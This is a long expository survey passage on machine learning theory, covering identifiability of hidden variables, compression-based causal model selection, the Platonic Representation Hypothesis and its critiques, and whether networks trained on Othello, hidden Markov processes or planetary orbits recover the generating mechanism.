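Data that arrive in sequence have the same problem. Ay and Crutchfield (2004), in *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, define a generator as a machine with hidden states and a rule that gives, for each state, the probabilities of the next state and the next output. Two different generators can produce a sequence of fair coin tosses. One has a single state and tosses a coin at every step. The other makes all its tosses before the start and stores the infinite list of results as its hidden state. At each step, it outputs the first result and removes it from the list. This second machine, which they call the shift generator, can produce any process if its starting list comes from the right distribution.

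Preferring small machines narrows the choice. In computational mechanics, the theory that Ay and Crutchfield extend, two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. The machine built from these states, the *ε-machine*, is the unique smallest optimal predictor of the process. For coin tosses it has one state, because no history helps predict the next toss.

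Ay and Crutchfield also show how to shrink a generator without changing the set of processes it can produce. They drop distinctions that never affect the output and merge states that have the same transition probabilities. In one of their examples, the hidden state is a point on a circle that moves by a fixed angle at each step, and the output shows only whether the point is in the upper or lower half. Four states can replace the infinitely many positions if the angle is a quarter turn, but no positions can be merged if the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn.

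They conclude that the choice of model is less arbitrary than it appears. But the smallest machine isn't necessarily the one that produced the data. For example, a casino that secretly plays back a very long recording of old coin tosses is running something like the shift generator, but the ε-machine for its output is still a single coin.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The usual remedies give the learner something besides the observations and restrict the form of the mechanism. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that models are unidentifiable when the distribution of their hidden variables doesn't depend on anything observed. It proposes using an *auxiliary variable*, which the learner observes alongside each datum and which affects the distribution of the hidden variables. Examples are the time of an observation, the observations before it, or the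 sound that accompanies a picture. The hidden variables must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known.

Suppose the first rectangle program varies its widths more at weekends, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. Width and height are still independent on both weekdays and weekends, but size and tallness have a correlation of −0.6 at weekends, so the second program no longer meets the requirement. Without the dates, the problem returns, because width and height are also independent in the pooled drawings and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues therefore applies to them.

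How much an auxiliary variable helps depends on what it changes. If only the average width differs at weekends, size and tallness remain independent on both weekdays and weekends, so the rotation goes undetected. Reizinger and colleagues note that, for a broad family of distributions, the hidden variables can be recovered only up to a linear transformation when the auxiliary variable controls each of them through a single quantity, such as its average.

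An additional assumption can solve this problem. *Sparse mechanism shift* is the assumption that only a few mechanisms change from one environment to the next. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies it to biological data. Suppose weekends raise the average width by 2 and holidays raise the average height by 2. Each change shifts one variable of the first program by 2, but shifts both variables of the second by about 1.4. A learner that assumes sparse changes will therefore choose width and height.

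According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), even with a suitable auxiliary variable, the guarantee requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, training that reaches the global optimum, and a family of approximations that includes the true distribution of the hidden variables given the data. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) adds that the method recovers the hidden variables themselves only in the limit of zero observation noise.

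*Contrastive learning* gets its additional information from pairs of versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph. Given one version, the learner has to pick out its partner from among unrelated items. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that this recovers the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, under conditions that Reizinger and colleagues summarise. The proof assumes that the hidden vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the partner's vector follows a *von Mises-Fisher distribution* around the first. This distribution is the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Scrambling the sphere could keep the points evenly spread, but it would move some likely partners apart and bring unlikely ones together, because only rotations and reflections preserve all the angles.

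For ordinary classification, a short calculation shows why the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues holds. Suppose the hidden vectors *z* of class *i* follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around a direction *vᵢ*, so their density is proportional to exp(*κ vᵢ · z*), where *κ* sets how tightly they cluster. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class *i* given *z* is proportional to the same expression. The network gives class *i* a probability proportional to exp(*wᵢ · f(x)*), where *f(x)* is its representation of the input and *wᵢ* is a vector of weights for the class. At the lowest possible loss the two sets of probabilities agree. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between classes *i* and *j* gives

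*κ*(*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*) · *z* = (*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*) · *f(x)*.

Each pair of classes gives one such linear equation. With enough classes pointing in different directions, the equations determine *f(x)* as a linear function of *z*.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data that met their assumptions. With 5 hidden variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the true hidden variables. This fell to 82.1 percent with 20 hidden variables, and to 65.5 percent with 5 variables clustered much more tightly around the class directions. The assumptions held in both cases, so meeting them doesn't ensure that a linear map from a trained network's representation will recover the hidden variables almost fully. Breaking the assumptions didn't always lower the figure much. It was 99.6 percent with Gaussian clusters and 85.4 percent with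 Laplace clusters, which are more sharply peaked.

All these results assume that a single function turns hidden variables into observations. The auxiliary variable, the partner or the class can change which hidden values are likely, but not how a given value appears in the data. If the rectangle program used an unrelated drawing function at weekends, the learner would face two separate problems, each with its own fixed distribution of hidden variables, and the ambiguity would return in both. For the same reason, knowing whether the shepherd or the postmistress wrote each slip isn't enough, because the writer's identity affects how a temperature becomes a word and the theorems require something that affects the temperature itself.

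### Compression across environments

Cause and effect can also be ambiguous in a single set of data. Suppose rainfall in a valley has a variance of 1, and the river's level equals the rainfall plus independent noise that also has a variance of 1. If the rainfall and noise are Gaussian, a reversed description fits equally well, in which the level has a variance of 2 and the rainfall is half the level plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. In a second valley, the rainfall has a variance of 4 but the river responds to it in the same way. Only the rainfall variance changes in the forward description, while all three numbers change in the reversed one, where the variance of the level rises to 5 and both the factor multiplying the level and the noise variance rise to 0.8.

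If ten valleys differ only in the variance of their rainfall, the forward description needs 12 numbers and the reversed one needs 30. At 10 bits per number, the descriptions take 120 and 300 bits. Both give the data the same probabilities, so the 180-bit difference comes entirely from the length of the model.

Wendong and colleagues use this difference to choose between causal models that fit equally well. They point out that data from several environments don't determine every causal direction by themselves, because without restrictions on the mechanisms or knowledge of what changed, each new environment could have altered everything. They therefore define *algorithmic causality* as a property of the program that a selection method picks, and don't try to recover the true causal graph. For example, rainfall algorithmically causes the river's level if the chosen program computes the probabilities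 of the level from the rainfall and contains no rule in the opposite direction.

To measure length, they restrict the programs to forms they can count, which gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A program can be shorter if it reuses distributions. Suppose it needs a rainfall distribution for each of ten environments and can choose from a menu of 18. Choosing separately for each environment takes 10 × log₂ 18, or about 42 bits. The program can instead list the distinct distributions it will use, then assign one to each environment. This takes about 18 bits for 2 distinct distributions, 33 bits for 4, and 43 bits for 7, which is no shorter than choosing separately.

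They ran an experiment with these same numbers, using ten observations per environment and data made from 2, 4 or 7 distinct distributions. Choosing the number of distributions by fit alone tended to find the true number, but sometimes gave more. Minimising the total length favoured simpler models that still fitted well. When there were 7 true distributions, the chosen number rose as each environment supplied more data. The experiment took the causal direction as given, so it tested how the method trades fit against reuse, not whether the method finds causes.

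The preference for causal structure also depends on the coding language. Wendong and colleagues describe a language that stores every distribution as a table of the same size, so all models have the same length and compression favours none of them. As in any two-part code, the length of the model also matters less as data accumulate. They say that with infinite data the method reduces to minimising expected code length, which leaves the same ties between models as before.

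They suggest that large language models might acquire causal structure in this way, since their training text comes from countless contexts that share mechanisms. But the usual training loss doesn't count the length of the model. Wendong and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that compute the same function in two contexts. One reuses a single network and the other uses one sophisticated network for everything, yet their losses are identical. Prequential coding might favour reuse, because a learner that has learned how rivers respond to rain in nine valleys needs less data from the tenth. Wendong and colleagues leave open whether trained language models do store and reuse mechanisms.

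### When two models almost agree

The guarantees for hidden variables require a perfect match with the distribution, which no trained network achieves. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the match is only close. It compares two models with each other, so its results don't depend on any assumption about a true generator. The models represent an input as a vector *f(x)* and each label as a vector *g(y)*, and the probability of a label is proportional to exp(*f(x) · g(y)*). GPT-2 and many other language models have this form, with tokens as the labels.

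If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their representations are linear transformations of each other. The reasoning is the same as for classification, with the second model in place of the true hidden variables. This result requires the representations and the label vectors to vary in every dimension, which takes more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which is easily enough.

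Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions while their representations stay far from any linear relation. In their construction, the inputs form one cluster for each label, and the second model arranges the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same answers but doesn't change the representations. When the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 when they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

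Two learners can come very close to the shortest code, and equally close, yet have representations with quite different geometries, because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose two models both give a photograph a 99.9 percent probability of showing a cat. The first gives 0.09 percent to dog and 0.01 percent to truck, and the second does the opposite. The KL divergence is only about 0.0025 bits, but the odds of dog against truck are 9 to 1 in one model and 1 to 9 in the other. Those odds help determine where the photograph lies in the representation. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that theorems like that of Reizinger and colleagues may need further assumptions before we can learn much from them about networks in practice.

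They found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same loss on test images, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a canonical correlation of only 0.55. The KL divergence between their distributions was about 1.1, nearly as large as the losses themselves, so the pair shows that networks with similar losses can differ internally, but not that networks with nearly identical distributions can. The representations also had only two dimensions, which may have made rearrangements more likely than in larger networks.

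Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance between distributions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so a disagreement about the labels dog and truck affects it even when both are very unlikely. If this distance is at most *ε* and the representations have *M* dimensions, their dissimilarity, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match, is at most 2*Mε*. The bound is informative only when *ε* is below 1/(2*M*), or 0.0005 for a representation with 1,000 dimensions. The distances between the CIFAR-10 networks were too large for the bound to be informative.

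Wider networks may learn more similar representations than the theory guarantees. In an experiment on points in a plane, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90 percent accuracy. The wider networks were closer to one another by the new distance, and their representations were more similar. These networks had at most 18 labels, so the result is only weak evidence about language models, which have tens of thousands.

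## Do different models converge because they observe one world?

Nielsen and colleagues compared small networks trained on the same photographs. Other researchers have compared networks that differ in their training data, methods and even modality (the kind of data, such as images or text), and found that they often encode the same items with similar geometry. This finding, called *representational convergence*, suggests a way to look for a common mechanism without knowing what it is. If models that share little except the world behind their data become more alike as they improve, that world may be the cause.

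*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for real things. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are shadows cast by events in one world.

### How alike the models are

Huh and colleagues compared networks by how each one relates the items to one another. Comparing the vectors number by number would be meaningless, because each network has its own axes and often its own number of coordinates. The inner product of two items' vectors measures how similar they are in that network, and the table of inner products for all pairs is the *kernel* of the representation. Huh and colleagues' main measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, finds the 10 items most similar to a given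 item in each network, computes the fraction that appear on both lists, and averages this over 1,024 items. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. The models that did best on a varied set of visual tasks had the most similar representations. The paper then compared how vision models represented images from Wikipedia with how language models represented the captions. Language models that compressed web text better, measured in bits per byte, had nearest neighbours among the captions that more closely matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images.

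The highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both modalities. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflected strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with most of the structure unexplained.

### Why models might end up alike

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that push models toward a common representation. The first is the number of tasks a model must handle. Many representations can separate cats from dogs, but fewer also support naming the breed, counting the legs and judging the distance. The second is model capacity. Two small networks may each find a different rough approximation to the best representation, while two large ones can both get close to it. The third is a bias toward simplicity. Large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend toward simple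 fits. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias gets stronger with size, which further narrows the range of representations that models learn.

The capacity argument assumes that a single best representation exists. If several are equally good, larger networks could settle on different ones. Some of the ambiguity in the identifiability theorems doesn't affect the argument. Rotating the hidden variables leaves all inner products unchanged, so the two programs that drew rectangles would have the same kernel. But the nonlinear scrambling in Locatello and colleagues' theorem does change the kernel, and capacity alone gives no reason to prefer one version.

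These pressures could make models agree without making them right. Huh and colleagues link the agreement to reality through an argument about data. Training minimises a network's average loss over a dataset, which they write as an expectation over *x* ~ dataset. They argue that more data also lowers the expected loss over *x* ~ reality, so the network captures the structure of the true data-generating process. But a larger sample only helps the network predict fresh data from the same source, as with the diaries copied from an almanac. The loss on that source measures the loss on reality only to the extent that the source records the world accurately.

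Huh and colleagues expect language models to make fewer false statements as they scale, provided that future training data are a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements. Their mathematical argument assumes perfect measurements.

### A world recorded without loss

Huh and colleagues idealise the world as a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown distribution. Each observation function is deterministic, so the same event always gives the same datum, and *bijective*, so each datum comes from exactly one event.

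Suppose the events are things that pass a harbour, and that gulls, owls and boats each make up a tenth of them. Pick two events that occur close together in time. The probability that they are a gull and a boat, in that order, is 0.04, and for an owl and a boat it is 0.01. If neighbouring events were unrelated, both probabilities would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Gulls therefore occur near boats four times as often as chance predicts, and owls exactly as often as chance predicts. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two events is the logarithm of this ratio:

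PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂( *P(a, b)* / (*P(a)* *P(b)*) ).

It is 2 bits for the gull and the boat and 0 for the owl and the boat.

Now a camera photographs every event, and a network learns from the photographs by contrastive learning. Its task is to tell pairs taken close together in time from pairs drawn independently. The result follows in five steps:

1. A pair of photographs *xₐ* and *x_b* occurs among the neighbouring pairs with probability *P(xₐ, x_b)* and among the independent pairs with probability *P(xₐ)P(x_b)*.
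2. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the best possible odds that a given pair is a neighbouring one are the ratio of these probabilities. For the gull and the boat they are 4 to 1.
3. The network computes the logarithm of the odds from the inner product *f(xₐ) · f(x_b)*. At the lowest possible loss, the inner product therefore equals the PMI of the two photographs, up to a constant. Huh and colleagues add a mild condition on the smoothness of the world so that vectors with exactly these inner products exist.
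4. Because the observation function is bijective, the photograph of a gull occurs exactly when a gull does. The photographs thus have the same probabilities, and the same PMI, as the events.
5. The same reasoning applies to a network trained on a written record with exactly one word for each event. Both kernels equal the PMI of the events up to a constant, so they match each other.

The shared kernel records only how often pairs of events occur near each other, which is less than the phrase "model of reality" might suggest. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't capture which event came first. A world in which thunder came just before lightning could have the same kernel as ours.

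The kernel also doesn't determine what the words refer to. Suppose the record-keeper always writes "owl" for a gull and "gull" for an owl. This rule is bijective too, so the kernel of the record matches the kernel of the photographs, although every entry about these birds is false. The proof assumes one distribution and one fixed rule for each modality, but not that the reports are true. It also assumes that every modality records every event. A photographer who goes out only on sunny days, or a newspaper that prints only unusual events, changes how often things appear together in the data, and the kernels can then differ even if each datum identifies its event.

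### When one word covers two events

Suppose the record-keeper writes "bird" for both gulls and owls. The word then has probability 0.2 and occurs near "boat" with probability 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Chance would give 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the ratio is 2.5 and the PMI is 1.32 bits. In the camera's kernel, the entries for gull and owl with the boat are 2 and 0, but in the written kernel both are 1.32. Unlimited data and perfect training wouldn't make the kernels match. Neither would the constant that the derivation allows, because it shifts every entry by the same amount and so preserves the 2-bit difference between gull and owl in the camera's kernel.

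Randomness in the observations causes the same problem when it lets two events produce the same datum. If the record-keeper tosses a coin to choose between "boat" and "ship", each word appears half as often as the boat, both overall and with gulls, so its PMI with "gull" is still 2 bits. But if poor light leads him to mistake half the gulls for owls and half the owls for gulls, both names have a PMI of 1.32 bits with "boat".

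Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds strictly only for bijective observations and fails for lossy or stochastic ones. They ask whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey a belief in free speech. For realistic data, they suggest a weaker hypothesis in which the information two signals share and the capacity of each model limit how well the representations can align. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

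In a preliminary test, they also took images with very detailed captions, had a language model summarise the captions at several shorter lengths, and measured the alignment between language and vision models at each length. Alignment was higher for the more detailed captions, as one would expect if lost information causes part of the mismatch. The test doesn't show how far alignment would rise if captions left out nothing.

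### Five claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines several claims that need different evidence. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five:

- *Shared structure*: representations from different languages and modalities have a common structure.
- *Growing overlap*: the common structure is growing.
- *Accuracy*: the common structure represents the world accurately.
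- *Growing accuracy*: its accuracy is increasing.
- *Fundamental reality*: it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All the other claims depend on the claim of shared structure. The claims of growing accuracy and fundamental reality also depend on the accuracy claim, but neither requires growing overlap. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the claim of shared structure. They reject the claim about fundamental reality and take no position on the rest, though they think there is considerable evidence for growing overlap.

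The score of 0.16, where chance would give 0.01, is evidence that the models share structure, and its rise with model quality is evidence that the overlap is growing. As evidence that the representations are also becoming more accurate, Huh and colleagues note that language models whose representations were closer to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This evidence is indirect, since larger models could improve on the tests and become more alike for separate reasons.

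### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity give high scores to unrelated representations. One of these is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two whole kernels on a scale from 0 to 1. For two independent sets of *n* Gaussian vectors with *d* coordinates each, its usual formula gives about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 vectors in each set, this is 0.5 for 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 for 4,096. Wider networks can therefore look more alike even when their representations have nothing in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is about 0.01 in this setting, whatever the width.

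Depth causes a similar problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled sets and set the zero point at the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed. If that score is 0.5, an observed score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

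They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-caption pairs as Huh and colleagues had. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As capability grew, the models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were, even at short range.

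Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. Under this hypothesis, networks still share structure and their overlap still grows, but only in local relations. This differs from the idealised world, where the entire kernel should match, not just the lists of neighbours.

### Denser collections of images and captions

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarser than it seems. Among 1,024 assorted images, a vision model and a language model may agree on a car's nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. With a million more images, they may find different but still good neighbours, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

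Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for each item's nearest neighbours in larger collections, first of 1 million items and then of 15 million. As the collection grew, the share of the 10 nearest neighbours that one vision model and one language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but identical representations would share all their neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of models within one modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

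When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of items at every collection size (about 10 items in a collection of 1,024), the agreement between modalities remained stable. They therefore argue that the local agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is agreement about broad categories. In the collection of a million items, stronger language models also lost their advantage when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 10 items, but regained it when they compared the nearest 1 percent. So the evidence supports growing overlap in broad categories, but not in finer distinctions.

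They also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and, using only the older models, fitted a line relating alignment to performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge. For the newer models, this line predicted alignment less accurately than their average alignment would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision models were all versions of one system, so the test doesn't show what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

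The same researchers re-examined how much captions limit alignment, using photographs in a thousand labelled categories and model-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, vision and language models agreed on the ranking of all distances between images only 51 to 58 percent as much as two vision models did. Within a single category, language models closely agreed on which captions were more alike, and vision models closely agreed on which images were, but the two groups arranged the items differently.

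Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap lies in how each modality organises information, not only in missing detail. This is plausible, though a longer caption doesn't necessarily add the details that matter to a vision model. Either way, the limit that Huh and colleagues left open seems to matter in practice.

### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

If models become alike because they become accurate, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. At most 4 models solved each hard problem, and at least 10 solved each easy one. The average similarity between models (CKA) was higher on the hard problems (0.897) than on the easy ones (0.830). Mathematics was an exception,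 with lower similarity on the hard problems (0.76) than on the easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

The absolute values mean little because the scores are not corrected for width. Unrelated Gaussian vectors with 2,048 coordinates would score about 0.91 on the 201 hard problems. The difference between hard and easy problems is more informative, since the two groups were of similar size and a mutual nearest-neighbour score differed in the same direction (0.645 for hard problems, 0.584 for easy ones). This difference is evidence against treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, at least outside mathematics.

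Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that models encode a problem similarly but work out their answers differently. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. If the drop is real, language models share structure mostly in how they encode their input.

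### What else could make models alike

One rival explanation is that the networks are built and trained in similar ways. Ramidi and Scharp point out that standard training objectives can impose a particular geometry. For example, contrastive losses pull matched items together and spread the others over a sphere, which could make separately trained encoders easier to map onto each other. If these shared methods cause the alignment, changing them should weaken it.

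Usama and Chang found that untrained language models, with random weights, were more similar to one another than trained ones were. CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones, and mutual nearest neighbours also showed more similarity among the untrained models. The 0.612 is oddly low, because Usama and Chang report 0.83 to 0.90 elsewhere for the same trained models, and width can inflate CKA for random networks. Still, untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their architecture and the text they receive.

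This explanation works less well between modalities. Nothing in the design of two networks determines which caption belongs to which image, yet their neighbours match much more closely with the correct captions than with shuffled ones. The content of the images and captions must therefore contribute. Some of that contribution could be superficial, such as when two captions contain the word "church" and both images show one.

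Models could develop similar representations because they share training data, without any deeper convergence. Usama and Chang cite Li and colleagues (2025) as evidence that overlap in data and tasks causes representational similarity. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement about broad categories unsurprising for models trained on overlapping material from the internet. In Huh and colleagues' experiments, the vision models that aligned best with language models were versions of CLIP, which are trained on images paired with text. Their alignment fell after further training to classify images. Vision models trained without text also align with language models above chance, so direct pairing isn't the whole explanation. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and similar interests can shape both the image and text data.

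Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than rare ones. The pattern is consistent with an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as is usual for estimation errors. Similar architectures do not obviously explain this pattern, but it would be expected if the models estimate the same quantities from data. Those quantities could be facts about the world or only about English usage.

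Bangachev and colleagues propose that the shared part is a list of which attributes each object has. Each model adds its own weights for the attributes, its own directions for representing them, and some noise. Objects that share many attributes are then neighbours in every good model, but the exact distances between them differ from model to model. This accounts for the agreement about neighbours that remained after the correction for network size. It would also fit the disagreement in dense collections, where many items share nearly all their attributes, so which ones are nearest depends on each model's weights and noise.

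Humans are another common cause. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary photographs record only the light that people can see, usually from human eye level, and that compression discards details people rarely notice. Recording equipment likewise follows the range of human hearing. They explain shared structure by saying that things occur together in human experience, people make texts and images that reflect this, and models pick up the resulting patterns. The world still influences the models, but always through the same kind of observer.

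A colour study reported by Huh and colleagues fits this account especially well. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by how language models represent them. Both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space in which distances are designed to reflect how different two colours look to people. This is good evidence that the arrangements share structure and accurately reflect human colour perception. But two colours that look alike can be different mixtures of wavelengths, so an arrangement that matches how colours look need not match the physical properties of the light.

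These explanations are compatible with one another and with a single world behind the data. To tell them apart, researchers would need models that lack one of the common causes. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing models trained on data from very different cultures, or comparing human-centred models with neural recordings from other primates.

### From agreement to reality

Even if models agreed strongly, we still wouldn't know what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and never be mistaken. A record of when the state occurs doesn't determine which description is right.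 Comparing kernels doesn't either, because two models that confuse horses with dogs in the same way have matching kernels. The record-keeper who swapped "gull" and "owl" is a simple case of the same problem.

Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it, so researchers should examine what representations do as well as how they are arranged. Usama and Chang ran one such test. A classifier trained on one model's representations predicted whether another model would answer correctly with 66 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of answers, depending on how they chose the problems. Models may therefore make little use of information about correctness even when they share it.

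Ramidi and Scharp object to the stronger claim about fundamental reality because much of what language describes isn't fundamental. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in hot water. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius doubles the number on the scale, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50. Models could agree perfectly about "hot" or "twice as hot" without having found anything in nature that corresponds to those terms. Fiction also contributes to the structure that models share, even though it isn't a record of observations.

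Huh and colleagues may not need such a strong claim. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge to a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a stronger one, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues' comparison with realism about scientific theories suggests the stronger reading, but in their formal argument an event can be an index that links observations and has no further physical meaning. None of the similarity measurements supports the stronger reading over the modest one.

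The modest reading can be tested where the generating process is known. Ramidi and Scharp propose building a simulated world with known hidden factors, producing images, sounds and descriptions from it, and training a separate model on each. Researchers could then compare the models with the hidden factors and with one another, and add noise to one modality to see when the agreement fails.

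## Do networks recover the mechanism when it is known?

In some experiments, researchers know what generated the data because they wrote the program or because the data follow a known physical law. The data then come from a single mechanism, and a simulator with fixed rules produces consistent data. If learning to predict ever leads a network to recover the mechanism, it should do so in these experiments.

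### Boards and hidden states

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps between itself and another disc of its own colour. The transcripts list only the square of each move, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, so the board was a hidden variable. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which re-examined the network, reports that the moves were chosen at random from the legal ones. The mechanism therefore consists of the rules and a random choice, with no strategy to learn.

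Researchers usually look for a hidden variable by training a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the variable from the network's internal vectors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the search to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in linking the models' features to the Othello board without supervision, and say the models learned very similar board features.

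*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used a mechanism with three hidden states. At each step it emits a token and may change state, with fixed probabilities. The tokens don't determine the state, so the most a predictor can have is a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Suppose the states are equally likely, and a token appears that the first state emits 80 percent of the time and the other two each emit 10 percent of the time. The belief becomes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the mechanism then keeps its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1, the belief before the next token is 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17.

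Three probabilities that add to 1 define a point in a triangle. For the machine in this experiment, the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. The researchers trained a transformer on the machine's tokens and found a two-dimensional projection of its internal vectors that closely resembled the fractal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time, contain the same geometry. It also proposes that transformers build this geometry by using attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, to move information around within the triangle.

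These are clear successes, but a belief state contains only what a predictor needs to know about the future. For the casino's replayed coin tosses, the belief state would represent only a single coin.

### Orbits without gravity

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network would use it on a new problem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had also gone from predicting positions to learning Newton's laws.

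They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, leaving out the small forces between planets. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. To turn coordinates into tokens, they divided a range of 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun into 7,000 equal bins, with one token for each bin. On new solar systems, the predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in position. Their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the previous position at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

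Vafa and colleagues then examined the network's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when a few examples fit many rules. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise in terms of relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which together determine how an orbit continues. They made 100 small data sets in which the output was a linear function of these quantities, and fine-tuned (trained further) a copy of the network on each. For comparison, they fitted an "oracle", a simple model that received the true quantities as input. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

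They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

*F* = *G m₁m₂*/*r²*,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. With 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, on five samples of the predicted forces. Each sample produced a different formula, such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), and three of the five didn't include the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

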